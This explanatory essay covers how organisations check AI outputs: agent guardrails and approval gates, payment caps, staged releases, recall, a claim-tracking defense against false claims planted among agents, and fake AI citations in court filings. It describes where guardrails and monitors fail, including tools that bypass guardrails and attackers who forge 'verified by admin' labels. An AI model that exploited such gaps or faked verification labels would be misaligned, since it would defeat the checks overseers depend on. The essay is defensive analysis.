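A check can delay an agent's action until the check finishes, or it can run while the agent keeps working. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the manual for the company's agent-building toolkit, describes both. A guardrail is a small program, often using a language model, that examines a request, an answer or an action and can stop the task. By default, a guardrail on the user's request starts at the same time as the agent. This saves time, but the agent may already have run tools by the time the guardrail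 stops the task. In blocking mode, the agent starts only after the guardrail has finished.

A parallel check protects the firm only if it finishes before the first action that matters. If the check takes two seconds and the agent needs eight to read an invoice before it can pay, the check finishes in time and delays nothing. If the agent can pay after one second, the check finishes a second too late. Blocking mode would prevent this, but it adds two seconds to every task. A developer can often do better by starting the check in parallel and making only the payment wait for it, which delays the faster agent by one second and doesn't delay the slower one.

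Without that wait, average times are a poor guide to safety. A check that normally takes two seconds may take twenty when the model provider is busy, and even the slow agent would then pay before the result arrived.

The guardrail's position also limits what it can stop:

| What the guardrail examines | When it runs | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Before or alongside the first agent | A mistake that a later agent makes |
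| The final answer | After the last agent has finished | A payment sent earlier in the task |
| A request to use a tool | Before that tool runs | Actions through tools that have no guardrail |
| A tool's result | After that tool has run | The tool's action |

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to put a check next to the tool that has the outside effect, rather than rely only on guardrails at the start and end of a task. The invoice firm would put a guardrail on its payment tool to compare the account number with the supplier's own details. Some tools bypass these guardrails, including the built-in tools that operate a computer, run shell commands or change files.

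### Hold points before irreversible steps

A hold point is a step that work cannot pass until someone approves it. On a building site, for example, an inspector may have to approve the steel reinforcement before workers pour concrete over it, because the steel is hard to inspect or move afterwards.

In OpenAI's toolkit, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval. When the agent tries to use the tool, the program saves the request and the state of the task instead of carrying out the request. A person or another program then approves or rejects it, and the task continues from the same point, even if the decision takes a long time. The sample code in the documentation approves every waiting request automatically, only to show how the mechanism works. A developer who copied it unchanged would let every request through without review.

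A hold point works best when it applies to few actions. If the invoice firm holds every payment, its clerk again has only 36 seconds for each check and a growing backlog. If it holds only payments above €50,000, and these make up 3% of its invoices, she has 30 to examine each day and can spend 16 minutes on each.

The firm also has to decide what happens if nobody answers a review request. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends that the system *fail closed*, which means refusing the action if the review times out. Under this rule, large payments stop whenever the clerk is ill, but if the system let them through instead, the hold point would have no effect when the reviewers were overloaded.

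Food manufacturers have a similar practice called positive release, under which a batch stays in the warehouse until it has passed its tests. Food Safety Magazine's *The Importance of a Positive Release Program* gives the example of a quality director in Seattle who learns that a batch has failed and orders his staff to hold it. They tell him it is already in Los Angeles because marketing insisted on shipping it to fill an order. A rule that depends on everyone's patience is likely to fail under this kind of pressure. Software can enforce a hold point more firmly, for instance by denying the agent permission to pay and letting the payment program act only on a recorded approval.

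### Caps on what rests on unchecked outputs

A hold point controls single actions, while a cap limits the total that may rest on unchecked ones. In the European Union, for example, a customer can make a contactless card payment of up to €50 without proving who they are, but after a number of such payments they have to do so, for instance by entering a PIN. According to the EBA, the EU's banking authority, the limit is either five payments in a row or €150 in total, and both need not apply.

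A thief could take €250 under a limit of five payments of up to €50 each, but no more than €150 under a limit on total spending, even by making dozens of small purchases. Limiting the number of payments contains the loss only because each payment has a limit too.

The invoice firm pays out €10 million a day, so with a two-day lag it has €20 million in unchecked payments outstanding. Suppose it caps this at €5 million. By Little's law,

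early payments per day = cap / lag

which gives €2.5 million, or 250 invoices. The other 750 have to wait for the clerk. If a backlog lengthens the lag to four days, the cap allows only 125 early payments a day. A cap therefore reduces early reliance automatically when checking falls behind, even if no manager has noticed the backlog.

The cap also reduces the worst-case loss. A fault that misdirected every payment would cost the firm €2.6 million with 500 payments outstanding, down from €10.4 million with 2,000. In return, the firm gives up the average gain of €4 on each of the 750 invoices that now wait, which comes to €750,000 a year. This is like paying for insurance, because early payment was still cheaper on average.

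A cap can fail if it limits the wrong thing. If ten agents each have their own cap and all use the same misread record, the firm can lose ten times what it planned for. A cap on payments also does not cover outputs that move no money themselves, such as a wrong price list, which may cost the firm nothing until 5,000 customers order from it.

### Staged release with automatic stops

A new version of an AI system may make errors that the old one didn't. Software companies often limit this risk with a staged release, in which the new version first handles a small share of the work and gets more if its results are good. The release stops automatically if errors exceed a set number.

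Suppose the invoice firm's old system misreads 1% of invoices, and the clerk checks every invoice that the new one reads. The binomial distribution gives the chance that the release stops:

| Invoices in the stage | Stop at | New version misreads 1% | New version misreads 3% | New version misreads 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 errors | 1.4% | 19% | 89% |
| 500 | 11 errors | 1.3% | 89% | Almost 100% |

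If errors are independent and the clerk recognizes all of them, a stage of 50 invoices will probably reveal a new version with a very high error rate, but it will usually miss one with three times the old version's error rate. The firm therefore needs a second, larger stage before it switches completely.

Each stage also has to last longer than the verification lag. If the firm gives the new version 1% of the invoices on Monday, 10% on Tuesday and all of them on Wednesday, the first results of a two-day check arrive when the release is complete. Some errors, including many software defects, take months to surface. Stages can't last that long, so a staged release protects only against the faults that show early.

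The stop should cover payments waiting to go out as well as new ones. It should also trigger when check results stop arriving, because otherwise a clerk's absence would look like a week without errors and the program would expand the release.

### Labels, links and recall

Factories have long had to use some parts before inspecting them. ISO's *Quality systems* (1994), a superseded edition of the ISO 9001 quality management standard, normally forbade manufacturers to use incoming material before verifying it, but made an exception for urgent production. The manufacturer then had to identify and record the material clearly enough "to permit immediate recall and replacement" if it turned out to be faulty.

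A manufacturer that used incoming material early still had to inspect it, and complete every other inspection specified in its plans, before the finished product could leave the factory. The standard thus allowed early reliance inside the factory but set a hold point before shipment, much like an agent that works in a private copy and keeps its payments in an outbox.

ISO also required manufacturers to reassess a measuring instrument's past results if it turned out to be badly calibrated. The same should apply to programs that check AI outputs. If a firm discovers that its checking program has been ignoring the last digit of each account number, every number the program approved is unverified again.

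To recall an AI output, a firm needs to know that it is unverified and where it has been used. The label "unverified" has to stay with the output when somebody copies it, and the firm has to record every decision that uses it. The label should also identify the unverified input. If 5% of a firm's records are unverified and a report uses 20 records chosen at random, the report has a 64% chance of containing at least one unverified record. Readers will soon ignore an "unverified" label that appears on most reports unless it gives them something specific to act on, such as an account number.

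Suppose the invoice firm's AI system misreads an account number on Monday and saves it in the supplier's file. The clerk finds the mistake on Wednesday. She first blocks the record, because otherwise someone could make another payment from it while she traces the earlier ones. The program then follows the links forward from the wrong number and finds these items:

| Item | How it used the number | What the clerk does |
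|---|---|---|
| Monday's payment, €10,000 | Directly from the invoice | Asks the bank to recall it |
| Tuesday's payment, €4,000 | From the supplier's file | Asks the bank to recall it |
| Thursday's payment, €6,000, still in the outbox | From the supplier's file | Cancels it and prepares a new one |
| A subsidiary's supplier file | As a copy | Replaces the number |
| The subsidiary's payment on Tuesday, €3,000 | From that copy | Asks the bank to recall it |
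| A note in the agent's memory | As a copy | Replaces the number |

The recall list contains €17,000 in payments already sent. If she had searched only the firm's own payments, she would have missed the subsidiary's €3,000 and the copy that could cause more wrong payments next month. The list leaves out the firm's cash forecast because it uses the invoice amount but not the account number. If the links recorded only what had used the supplier's file, and not which details, she would have to examine the forecast too.

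Gaps in the record compound with each link. If each use of an output has a 95% chance of being recorded, the program will miss about one in seven items that are three links away. Someone who reads an account number over the phone or types it into a private spreadsheet usually leaves no link in the record.

### Tracking claims between agents

Xie and colleagues automated this kind of tracking for teams of AI agents. Their program sits between the agents and processes each message before the next agent can read it:

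1. A language model splits the message into single claims that can be checked separately, such as which file contains the data.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with those that the program has already confirmed. It marks the claim green if it follows from them, red if it contradicts them, and yellow if they don't settle the matter.
3. In "speed" mode, the program forwards yellow claims with an uncertainty tag. In "strict" mode, it looks for outside evidence on every yellow claim. In "balanced" mode, it does this only for claims from the most influential agents, such as a coordinator.
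4. If a claim is red, the program returns the message to the agent that wrote it, together with the conflicting evidence. If several rewrites fail, it removes the red claims and forwards the rest.

The program stores the claims and links between them in a graph. It can also build this graph from old messages, so an auditor can trace how an error spread.

The researchers planted false claims in three of the frameworks they had attacked earlier. They counted a run as safe if it produced a usable result without the false claim:

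| Defense | Runs in which the claim did not reach the final result | Tokens per safe run | Time per safe run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own messages | 32% | 12,749 | 92 seconds |
| Speed | 89% | 21,227 | 150 seconds |
| Balanced | 93% | 30,844 | 180 seconds |
| Strict | 94% | 57,610 | 218 seconds |

Strict mode kept the claim out of only about one more run in a hundred than balanced mode did, a difference that could be due to chance with roughly 1,080 runs per mode. It also used 87% more tokens.

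The averages include plainly worded claims, which rarely succeeded even without a defense. When these are excluded, speed mode stopped the claim in about 86% of runs and strict mode in about 93%. The weakest result was in LangGraph, where speed mode stopped claims presented as company policy only 58% of the time.

Screening messages without blocking them achieved almost nothing. When the researchers left the screening on but stopped blocking and returning messages, the false claim stayed out of the final result in 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% without any defense. This version also used the most tokens of any tested in that comparison.

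A wrong green label is especially harmful because the program then treats the claim as confirmed and judges later claims against it. In a test on human-labeled claims, 80% of the small model's green labels were correct. This estimate is very rough, because the published percentages fit a test of 52 claims with only five green labels.

The defense would also have trouble with the invoice firm's misread account number. The first time the number appeared, no confirmed claim would contradict it, so the defense would mark it yellow. Speed mode would tag it and pass it on. Strict mode would catch it only if the program could check the number against the supplier's letter or similar evidence. Xie and colleagues gave the program a knowledge base they had built, and a firm may not have one that covers its own suppliers.

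### When someone exploits the lag

Their tests also left out attackers who observe a defense and adapt to it. Such an attacker can choose the most costly outputs and act before the check returns, whereas accidental errors affect small and large payments alike.

Banks in the United States face this problem with paper cheques. By law, they must usually let customers use deposited money within a day or two, but it can take weeks to discover that a cheque is fake. The Federal Trade Commission's *Don't bank on a "cleared" check* (2020) explains how fraudsters use this gap. In its example, someone deposits a $1,000 cheque and sends $600 on at the fraudster's request. When the bank discovers the fake, it withdraws the full $1,000, so the victim loses $600.

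Each part of the fraud exploits the victim's early reliance on the cheque. Fake cheques often look genuine even to bank employees, according to the FTC, so a quick inspection often won't catch them. Some fraudsters tell the victim to wait until the cheque has "cleared", which makes provisional money look final. They ask for gift cards or wire transfers because these are almost impossible to reverse. People reported more than 27,000 such frauds in 2019, with a median loss of $1,988, compared with $320 for all types of fraud.

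For the invoice firm, early payment depended on being able to recover misdirected money, and an attacker removes that chance. When the firm could recover 90% of a misdirected payment, it could tolerate an error rate of about 1.7%. If fraudsters empty the account at once, early payment loses money on average when more than 0.2% of invoices are forged (20 / 10,000). That rate won't stay constant, since a fraudster who succeeds with one forged invoice will probably send more.

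The firm's past error rate is also a poor guide to how much it could lose. Under the €5 million cap, an accidental error rate of 1% means about €50,000 is in the wrong accounts at any time. An attacker who finds a way to make the system accept forged invoices could divert the full €5 million, 100 times as much. The firm should therefore set the cap according to what it could afford to lose, however accurate the system has been.

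American banking rules apply this idea to cheques. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Availability of Funds and Collection of Checks (Regulation CC) Threshold Adjustments* (2024) sets the minimum that banks must release the next day, for certain deposits, at $275 from July 2025. A bank may also depart from the normal release schedule if the cheques deposited on one day total more than $6,725 (Federal Register, 2024).

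Because the threshold applies to the day's total, a fraudster can't avoid it by splitting a large cheque into several smaller ones on the same day. But the median loss suggests that many fake cheques are below the threshold, so it probably limits the largest losses more than it prevents the fraud. A bank may also release more than the law requires, which increases the risk.

The invoice firm can likewise add up everything it owes to each bank account instead of looking at each invoice separately. It can also refuse to pay early to any account that is new or has just changed, since a fraudster posing as a supplier has to give a new account number. This would delay some honest suppliers, but only once for each account.

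Attackers can also imitate the labels meant to stop them. Some of the false claims in Xie and colleagues' experiments came with phrases such as "verified by admin". A label that is only part of a message's text is therefore weak evidence that the claim was checked. The program that ran the check has to store the result where neither the sender nor the agents can change it.

A fraudster who knows the firm's routine may submit forged invoices on a Friday evening, when nobody will check them until Monday. A lower cap at weekends would limit the damage. Someone could also flood the firm with forged invoices to use up the cap and force honest suppliers to wait. Separate caps for each supplier would confine that disruption, but the firm would still need an overall cap, since fifty invented suppliers with a cap of €100,000 each could take €5 million.

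## Who must check and who bears the loss

The invoice firm's caps and hold points protect it because it pays for its own checks and bears most of its own losses. But often one person saves time by using AI and others have to check the result. Suppose a manager saves four hours by having an AI system write a report, and skips a one-hour check. She sends the report to 15 colleagues, who each spend 20 minutes looking up its figures, for a total of five hours. The company is an hour worse off than if she had written the report herself. If she had checked it and her colleagues had trusted her check, the company would have saved three hours.

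*AI Debt* (2026) argues that measuring only the user's productivity hides this loss. It defines AI debt as the accumulated obligation to repair AI outputs that people produced faster than they validated them. The debt has a principal, an interest rate and a debtor, but somebody else often bears the burden. In the manager's case, the principal could be the hour of checking she skipped, and the interest could be the extra work created when colleagues build on a wrong figure. Its proposed remedies include registers of unchecked work, automated tests of citations and rights for recipients.

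The paper, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, offers a conceptual framework and reviews evidence from law, office work, education, academic publishing and professional services. It supports the claim that burdens can shift to recipients in many fields, but not any particular estimate of their size.

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) gives two examples of the burden on recipients. One is cURL, an open-source program for transferring data, whose volunteer maintainers receive reports of possible security flaws. In 2025 about 20% of the reports were AI-generated, and the share of all reports that were valid fell to roughly 5%, so the maintainers had to read about 20 reports to find one real flaw. AI can explain only part of this, since at least three quarters of all reports were both invalid and not AI-generated. The project's lead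 considered dropping the rewards for reporting flaws, which would also have cost honest researchers money.

The other example shows that recipients may not check at all. An examination of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, found fabricated citations in at least 50. Three to five experts had already reviewed each of those papers, and none of them noticed the fabrications.

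### Two documents with invented references

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte, for which it had agreed to pay about A$440,000. The report examined the computer system that applies penalties to people on unemployment benefits. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

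The department published a corrected version in early October, about three months after the original, and said that the recommendations had not changed. The new version disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The refund went to the government, although Rudge had done the checking.

In the second case, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on 9 April 2026 on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Lawyers at another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found errors in it and told Sullivan & Cromwell, whose lead lawyer learned of them on 16 April. Two days later, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) wrote to the judge to apologize and to correct 21 paragraphs of the motion. Many of the corrections are to page numbers or case details, but others replace quotations.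 The firm attributed some of the errors to AI and others, wholly or partly, to people.

Sullivan & Cromwell already required its lawyers to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI. They were taught to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the office manual required them to check every AI answer and citation independently. The lawyers who prepared the motion did not follow the AI policy, and the firm's separate review of the motion's citations missed the errors.

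The letter gives no figure for what the mistake cost. The firm had to review all its filings in the case again and file a corrected motion, while the judge and the other lawyers spent time on errors they had not made. The liquidators seem to have lost little. On 22 April the judge allowed them to start gathering information in the United States, according to Law360's *Prince Global Holdings Limited and Paul Pretlove*.

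In both cases, an outside expert found the error by reading the document closely. Opponents in court have a strong reason to read closely, and a published government report may attract specialists, but an internal memo with the same errors might never have such a reader.

### Whether sanctions have reduced fake citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about material that AI made up. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States. People without a lawyer account for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) counts 76 confirmed or suspected cases in the United Kingdom up to early September.

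The numbers have risen quickly, even among lawyers:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cases involving a lawyer | 4 | 14 | 207 | 361 by early October |
| Canadian decisions that identify fictitious citations | Not given | 7 | 80 | 51 by 13 April |

The Canadian figures come from National Magazine (2026) and include people without lawyers. In about three quarters of these decisions, the court found or presumed that AI had produced the fake cases. If the American pace holds, there will be about 465 cases involving lawyers in 2026, more than twice as many as in 2025.

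American courts have been punishing lawyers for acting on unverified AI output since June 2023, when a judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca*. Vaquill AI found a recorded sum of money in only 158 of the 587 cases involving lawyers. The median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. It found a professional sanction in 116 cases. Similar errors can lead to anything from a warning to a suspension, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026).

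Cao nevertheless claims that sanctions keep lawyers checking. In Cao's model, a check is worthwhile if its ability to tell good work from bad, multiplied by the difference in value between them, is at least as great as its cost. Sanctions and damage to a lawyer's reputation increase the loss from a bad filing, so lawyers should keep checking even if it takes longer. As evidence, Cao cites two court actions from 2023, a sanctions decision and a standing order that requires lawyers to certify their use of AI, but neither shows that lawyers now check more.

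The case count shows that sanctions have not reduced the number of fake citations that reach court decisions. It is harder to judge whether sanctions have made lawyers check more often, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. As with AI-written code, a growing number of AI-assisted filings could produce more bad briefs even if lawyers had become more careful. AI use has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

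Courts may also be getting better at finding fake citations. The database grew from 149 cases to 690 between June and December 2025. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) argues that better detection is unlikely to explain this, since better detection should also have revealed more cases from 2023 and 2024. That is weak evidence, because judges rarely recheck citations in closed cases. Court decisions also come months after the filings, so the 2026 figures partly reflect how lawyers behaved in 2025.

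A small fine is unlikely to change much by itself. Suppose checking a brief's citations takes time worth $1,200, and an unchecked brief has a 5% chance of leading to a sanction. At the median fine of $3,000, skipping the check costs the lawyer an average of $150. A lawyer who considered only money wouldn't check unless getting caught cost at least $24,000. Suspension or the loss of a major client can easily cost that much. People without a lawyer, the largest group in the database, have no license or practice to lose, so this kind of deterrence hardly applies to them.

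### Checking once before release

Checking an output often takes less work if the producer does it, because one check serves every recipient. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, add that recipients differ in their ability to check. They use the term *judgement burden* for the expertise and effort needed to tell usable AI output from unusable output. A strong student may notice a wrong definition that a weak student would memorize. Dang and Nguyen therefore expect weaker students to gain most when an expert checks the material first.

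One study examined a compulsory first-year economics course at a British university. In 2024/25 the lecturer for the second half, on macroeconomics, used Google's NotebookLM to turn course documents into podcasts, lists of questions and answers, and study guides. A teaching assistant whom the students knew checked all of these materials against the source documents and corrected them before release. Students received no such materials in the first half of the course, on microeconomics, and the previous year's students received none in either half.

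Each year had 85 students, and each student received a mark out of 50 for each half of the course, which gives 340 marks from 170 students. Dang and Nguyen compared how the average mark for each half changed between the two years:

| Half of the course | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the materials in either year | 35.87 | 34.26 | −1.61 |
| With the materials in 2024/25 | 34.12 | 34.85 | +0.73 |

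The estimated effect is 2.34 marks, the difference between the two changes. Most of it comes from the fall in the first half. The method assumes that marks in the second half would also have fallen without the materials, and one earlier year is not enough to test this.

Most of the gains were among weaker results. The number of marks below 30, the boundary for an upper-second-class degree, fell from 20 to 9 in the second half, which had the materials, and rose from 6 to 16 in the first. The share below the boundary in the second half fell by 24.7 percentage points relative to the first. This result held when the researchers removed up to eight of the lowest-scoring students from the earlier year, but the average effect shrank to 1.41 marks and was no longer statistically significant. Students may also have moved revision time from the first half to the second because it had better materials,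 which would produce the same pattern without more learning overall.

The study does not show whether checking by the producer works better than checking by the recipient. Testing that would require a third group that received the same materials unchecked. Weaker students might have gained from extra podcasts and quizzes even if the assistant had not checked them. Dang and Nguyen acknowledge this and point to an experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs who had to judge an AI adviser's suggestions themselves. Strong performers did better with the adviser and weak ones did worse, which fits Dang and Nguyen's argument, though the setting was very different.

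Checking the materials before release appears to take less time overall than leaving the checking to students. The team spent about 30 minutes a week for five weeks producing and checking the materials, which comes to 2.5 hours, or 1.8 minutes per student. If each of the 85 students had spent ten minutes a week checking them, they would have spent about 71 hours altogether. The 30 minutes is the assistant's own estimate, and a subject with less settled source material could take much longer.

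Interviews with 36 students suggest that they trusted the label because of the person behind it. "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA [graduate teaching assistant]," one said. Another said it made him more critical because he could ask deeper questions. But students can keep trusting a label after the checking has become careless. Dang and Nguyen recommend recording who checked what and when, particularly as the volume of material grows.

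### Rules that forbid early reliance

For some decisions, the law does not let the user weigh speed against error. Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires "check then use" for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

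The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate. A second exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the two-person requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception could remove much of the protection, because police and border authorities are among the most likely users of such systems. The EU has postponed the rule's start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

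The word "separately" matters because a second check catches fewer errors when it isn't independent of the first. Suppose each officer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both confirm only 1%. If they look at the same misleading photograph, the second might confirm half of the false matches that the first confirmed, and 5% would get through. If the second officer signs whatever the first has signed, 10% get through, the same as with one officer.

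Courts also require the producer to check. Lawyers must already read the cases they cite, and some courts now require an explicit assurance that they have checked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Lawyers who use specialized tools still need to check, since the library cites research that found made-up content in 17% to 33% of answers from leading legal research tools. But an assurance adds protection only if the lawyer checks before signing it. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI and decided against it, according to Vaquill AI.

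### Paying for errors afterwards

Under liability, a firm chooses which outputs to check and pays for the damage if it chooses badly. The advantage over a fixed rule is that the firm usually knows more than a lawmaker about its own errors and costs. For example, it can pay small invoices before checking them and hold large ones until it has checked them.

This works only if the firm pays for enough of the damage. In the earlier example, a check cost €2, 1% of outputs were wrong and each error did €500 of damage. If courts make the firm pay the full damage whenever a victim traces an error to it, checking saves the firm money only if victims trace more than 40% of the errors. If they trace only 10%, the firm would have to pay more than €2,000 for each traced error, over four times the damage, for checking to save it money.

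Liability can also fall on someone who had no chance to check. In a trademark case in New York, a lawyer repeatedly filed briefs with fake citations. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. The lawyer had put that brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. In February 2026 the judge sanctioned him by entering a default judgment against his client, who therefore lost the case. The client may be able to sue the lawyer, but that would take more time and money.

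In October the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had reported the fake citations. This nearly solves the cost shifting that *AI Debt* describes, because the producer pays the person who did the checking. A Canadian lawyer has to pay the Law Society of Ontario, the profession's regulator, $31,150 in costs over AI-fabricated citations. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) said this was the highest such sum in Canada. Both awards came only after formal proceedings, and a colleague who spends 20 minutes correcting a report has no practical way to be compensated for that time.

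Money is also a poor remedy for some errors. Compensation for a wrongful arrest does not undo the arrest, so checking before acting makes more sense for a facial recognition match than for most invoices.

### Reporting whether a system can be checked

A regulator can also require evidence that checks exist before it allows a system into use. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, propose a reporting standard for this called Verification Coverage. It applies to a particular use of an AI system instead of the model in general, since a model that is good at one task may fail at a similar one. The standard has six components, which the invoice firm could meet as follows:

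| Component | What has to be in place | At the invoice firm |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Real use stays within the authorized purpose | The system reads only approved types of invoice |
| Verifier strength | Somebody or something can check the outputs | The clerk has the suppliers' own bank details |
| Monitoring maturity | A sound plan for detecting later failures | Random audits every month |
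| Accountability clarity | A named party is responsible | The finance director answers for errors |
| Contestability | Affected people can get reasons and appeal | Suppliers can dispute a missing payment |
| Revocation readiness | Set conditions for restricting or stopping use | Early payment stops above a set error rate |

Each component v scores 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 if it is not. The overall result is the lowest of the six:

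VC = min(v₁, …, v₆)

If the firm has everything except an appeal route for suppliers, it would score 83% on an average but scores zero under the minimum rule. A system can't be authorized if it scores zero on any required component. Even with a one on every component, it only becomes eligible for the responsible institution to consider. Konrad and colleagues chose this rule because a strong benchmark result does not help someone who has no way to challenge a wrong decision.

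The rule could be very strict in practice. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found a prospective study of performance after release in the documents for only 62. If regulators required such a study, the other 630 devices would fail, and patients could lose some that work well. Some of the manufacturers may monitor their devices without saying so in the documents. For uses that nobody can check, Konrad and colleagues would still let AI support a named person who makes the decision, but would not let it act alone.

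Konrad and colleagues describe the standard as a structured report, not a validated score. Its main weakness is that a component can be present but ineffective. A clerk who approves every payment without reading it could receive the same score of 1 for verifier strength as one who compares every digit. Konrad and colleagues also ask for data on the evaluators' accuracy, but the simple score records only whether the component is adequately documented.

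### When a check becomes a signature

Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* expects many required checks to become formalities. Each review takes a person's time, so an organization that multiplies its decisions can keep a reviewer's name on each one while leaving the reviewer too little time to examine them. The essay cites the American health insurer Cigna, whose doctors reportedly used a system to deny claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, one doctor could sign 24,000 denials in an eight-hour day, compared with 160 reviews at three minutes per claim.

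The essay proposes measuring *accountability elasticity*, which is how much an institution's capacity to explain, stop and correct decisions grows as its use of AI grows. A rough version is the percentage growth in checking divided by the percentage growth in output, so a value of 1 would mean that checking grew as fast as output. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew by 210% while those with a commented human review grew by about 67%, an elasticity of roughly 0.3.

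*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on Futurium, a forum hosted by the European Commission, treats the errors at Sullivan & Cromwell as conclusive proof that human review cannot catch AI mistakes. It also argues that a signature can make matters worse by moving legal responsibility to a radiologist or compliance officer who never had time to check the output. People's tendency to defer to automated advice adds to the problem.

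The court filing proves much less than that. The lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell did not follow the rule requiring an independent check, and people at another firm found the errors within a week. This suggests that people can catch such mistakes if they have the time and a reason to look. The post's claim about responsibility is much stronger. If a hospital asks a radiologist to sign 1,000 AI readings in a shift, she has less than half a minute for each, and punishing her for a missed tumor won't give her more time. The hospital should bear the liability because it sets the workload.

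The post favors making the models more reliable. That would reduce errors, but reviewers still would not know which of the remaining outputs are wrong, and rarer errors are harder to notice. Mototsugu Shiraki, a reader, replied that what matters is whether others can observe and audit the human judgment. An auditor could, for example, plant known errors among the radiologist's scans and record how many she finds and how long she spends on each scan.

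The Stanford essay recommends deciding in advance where an AI system must pause, who reviews its work there and what authority that person has. A hospital could then limit each radiologist to the number of scans she can examine, and either hire more staff or let the remaining scans wait. Hiring costs money and waiting delays some patients, but signing off on unexamined scans would only hide the shortage. People affected by a decision also need a way to challenge it. In the Cigna example, patients received vaguely worded denials and had to appeal, so people who were ill had to find errors that the company's doctors could have caught.
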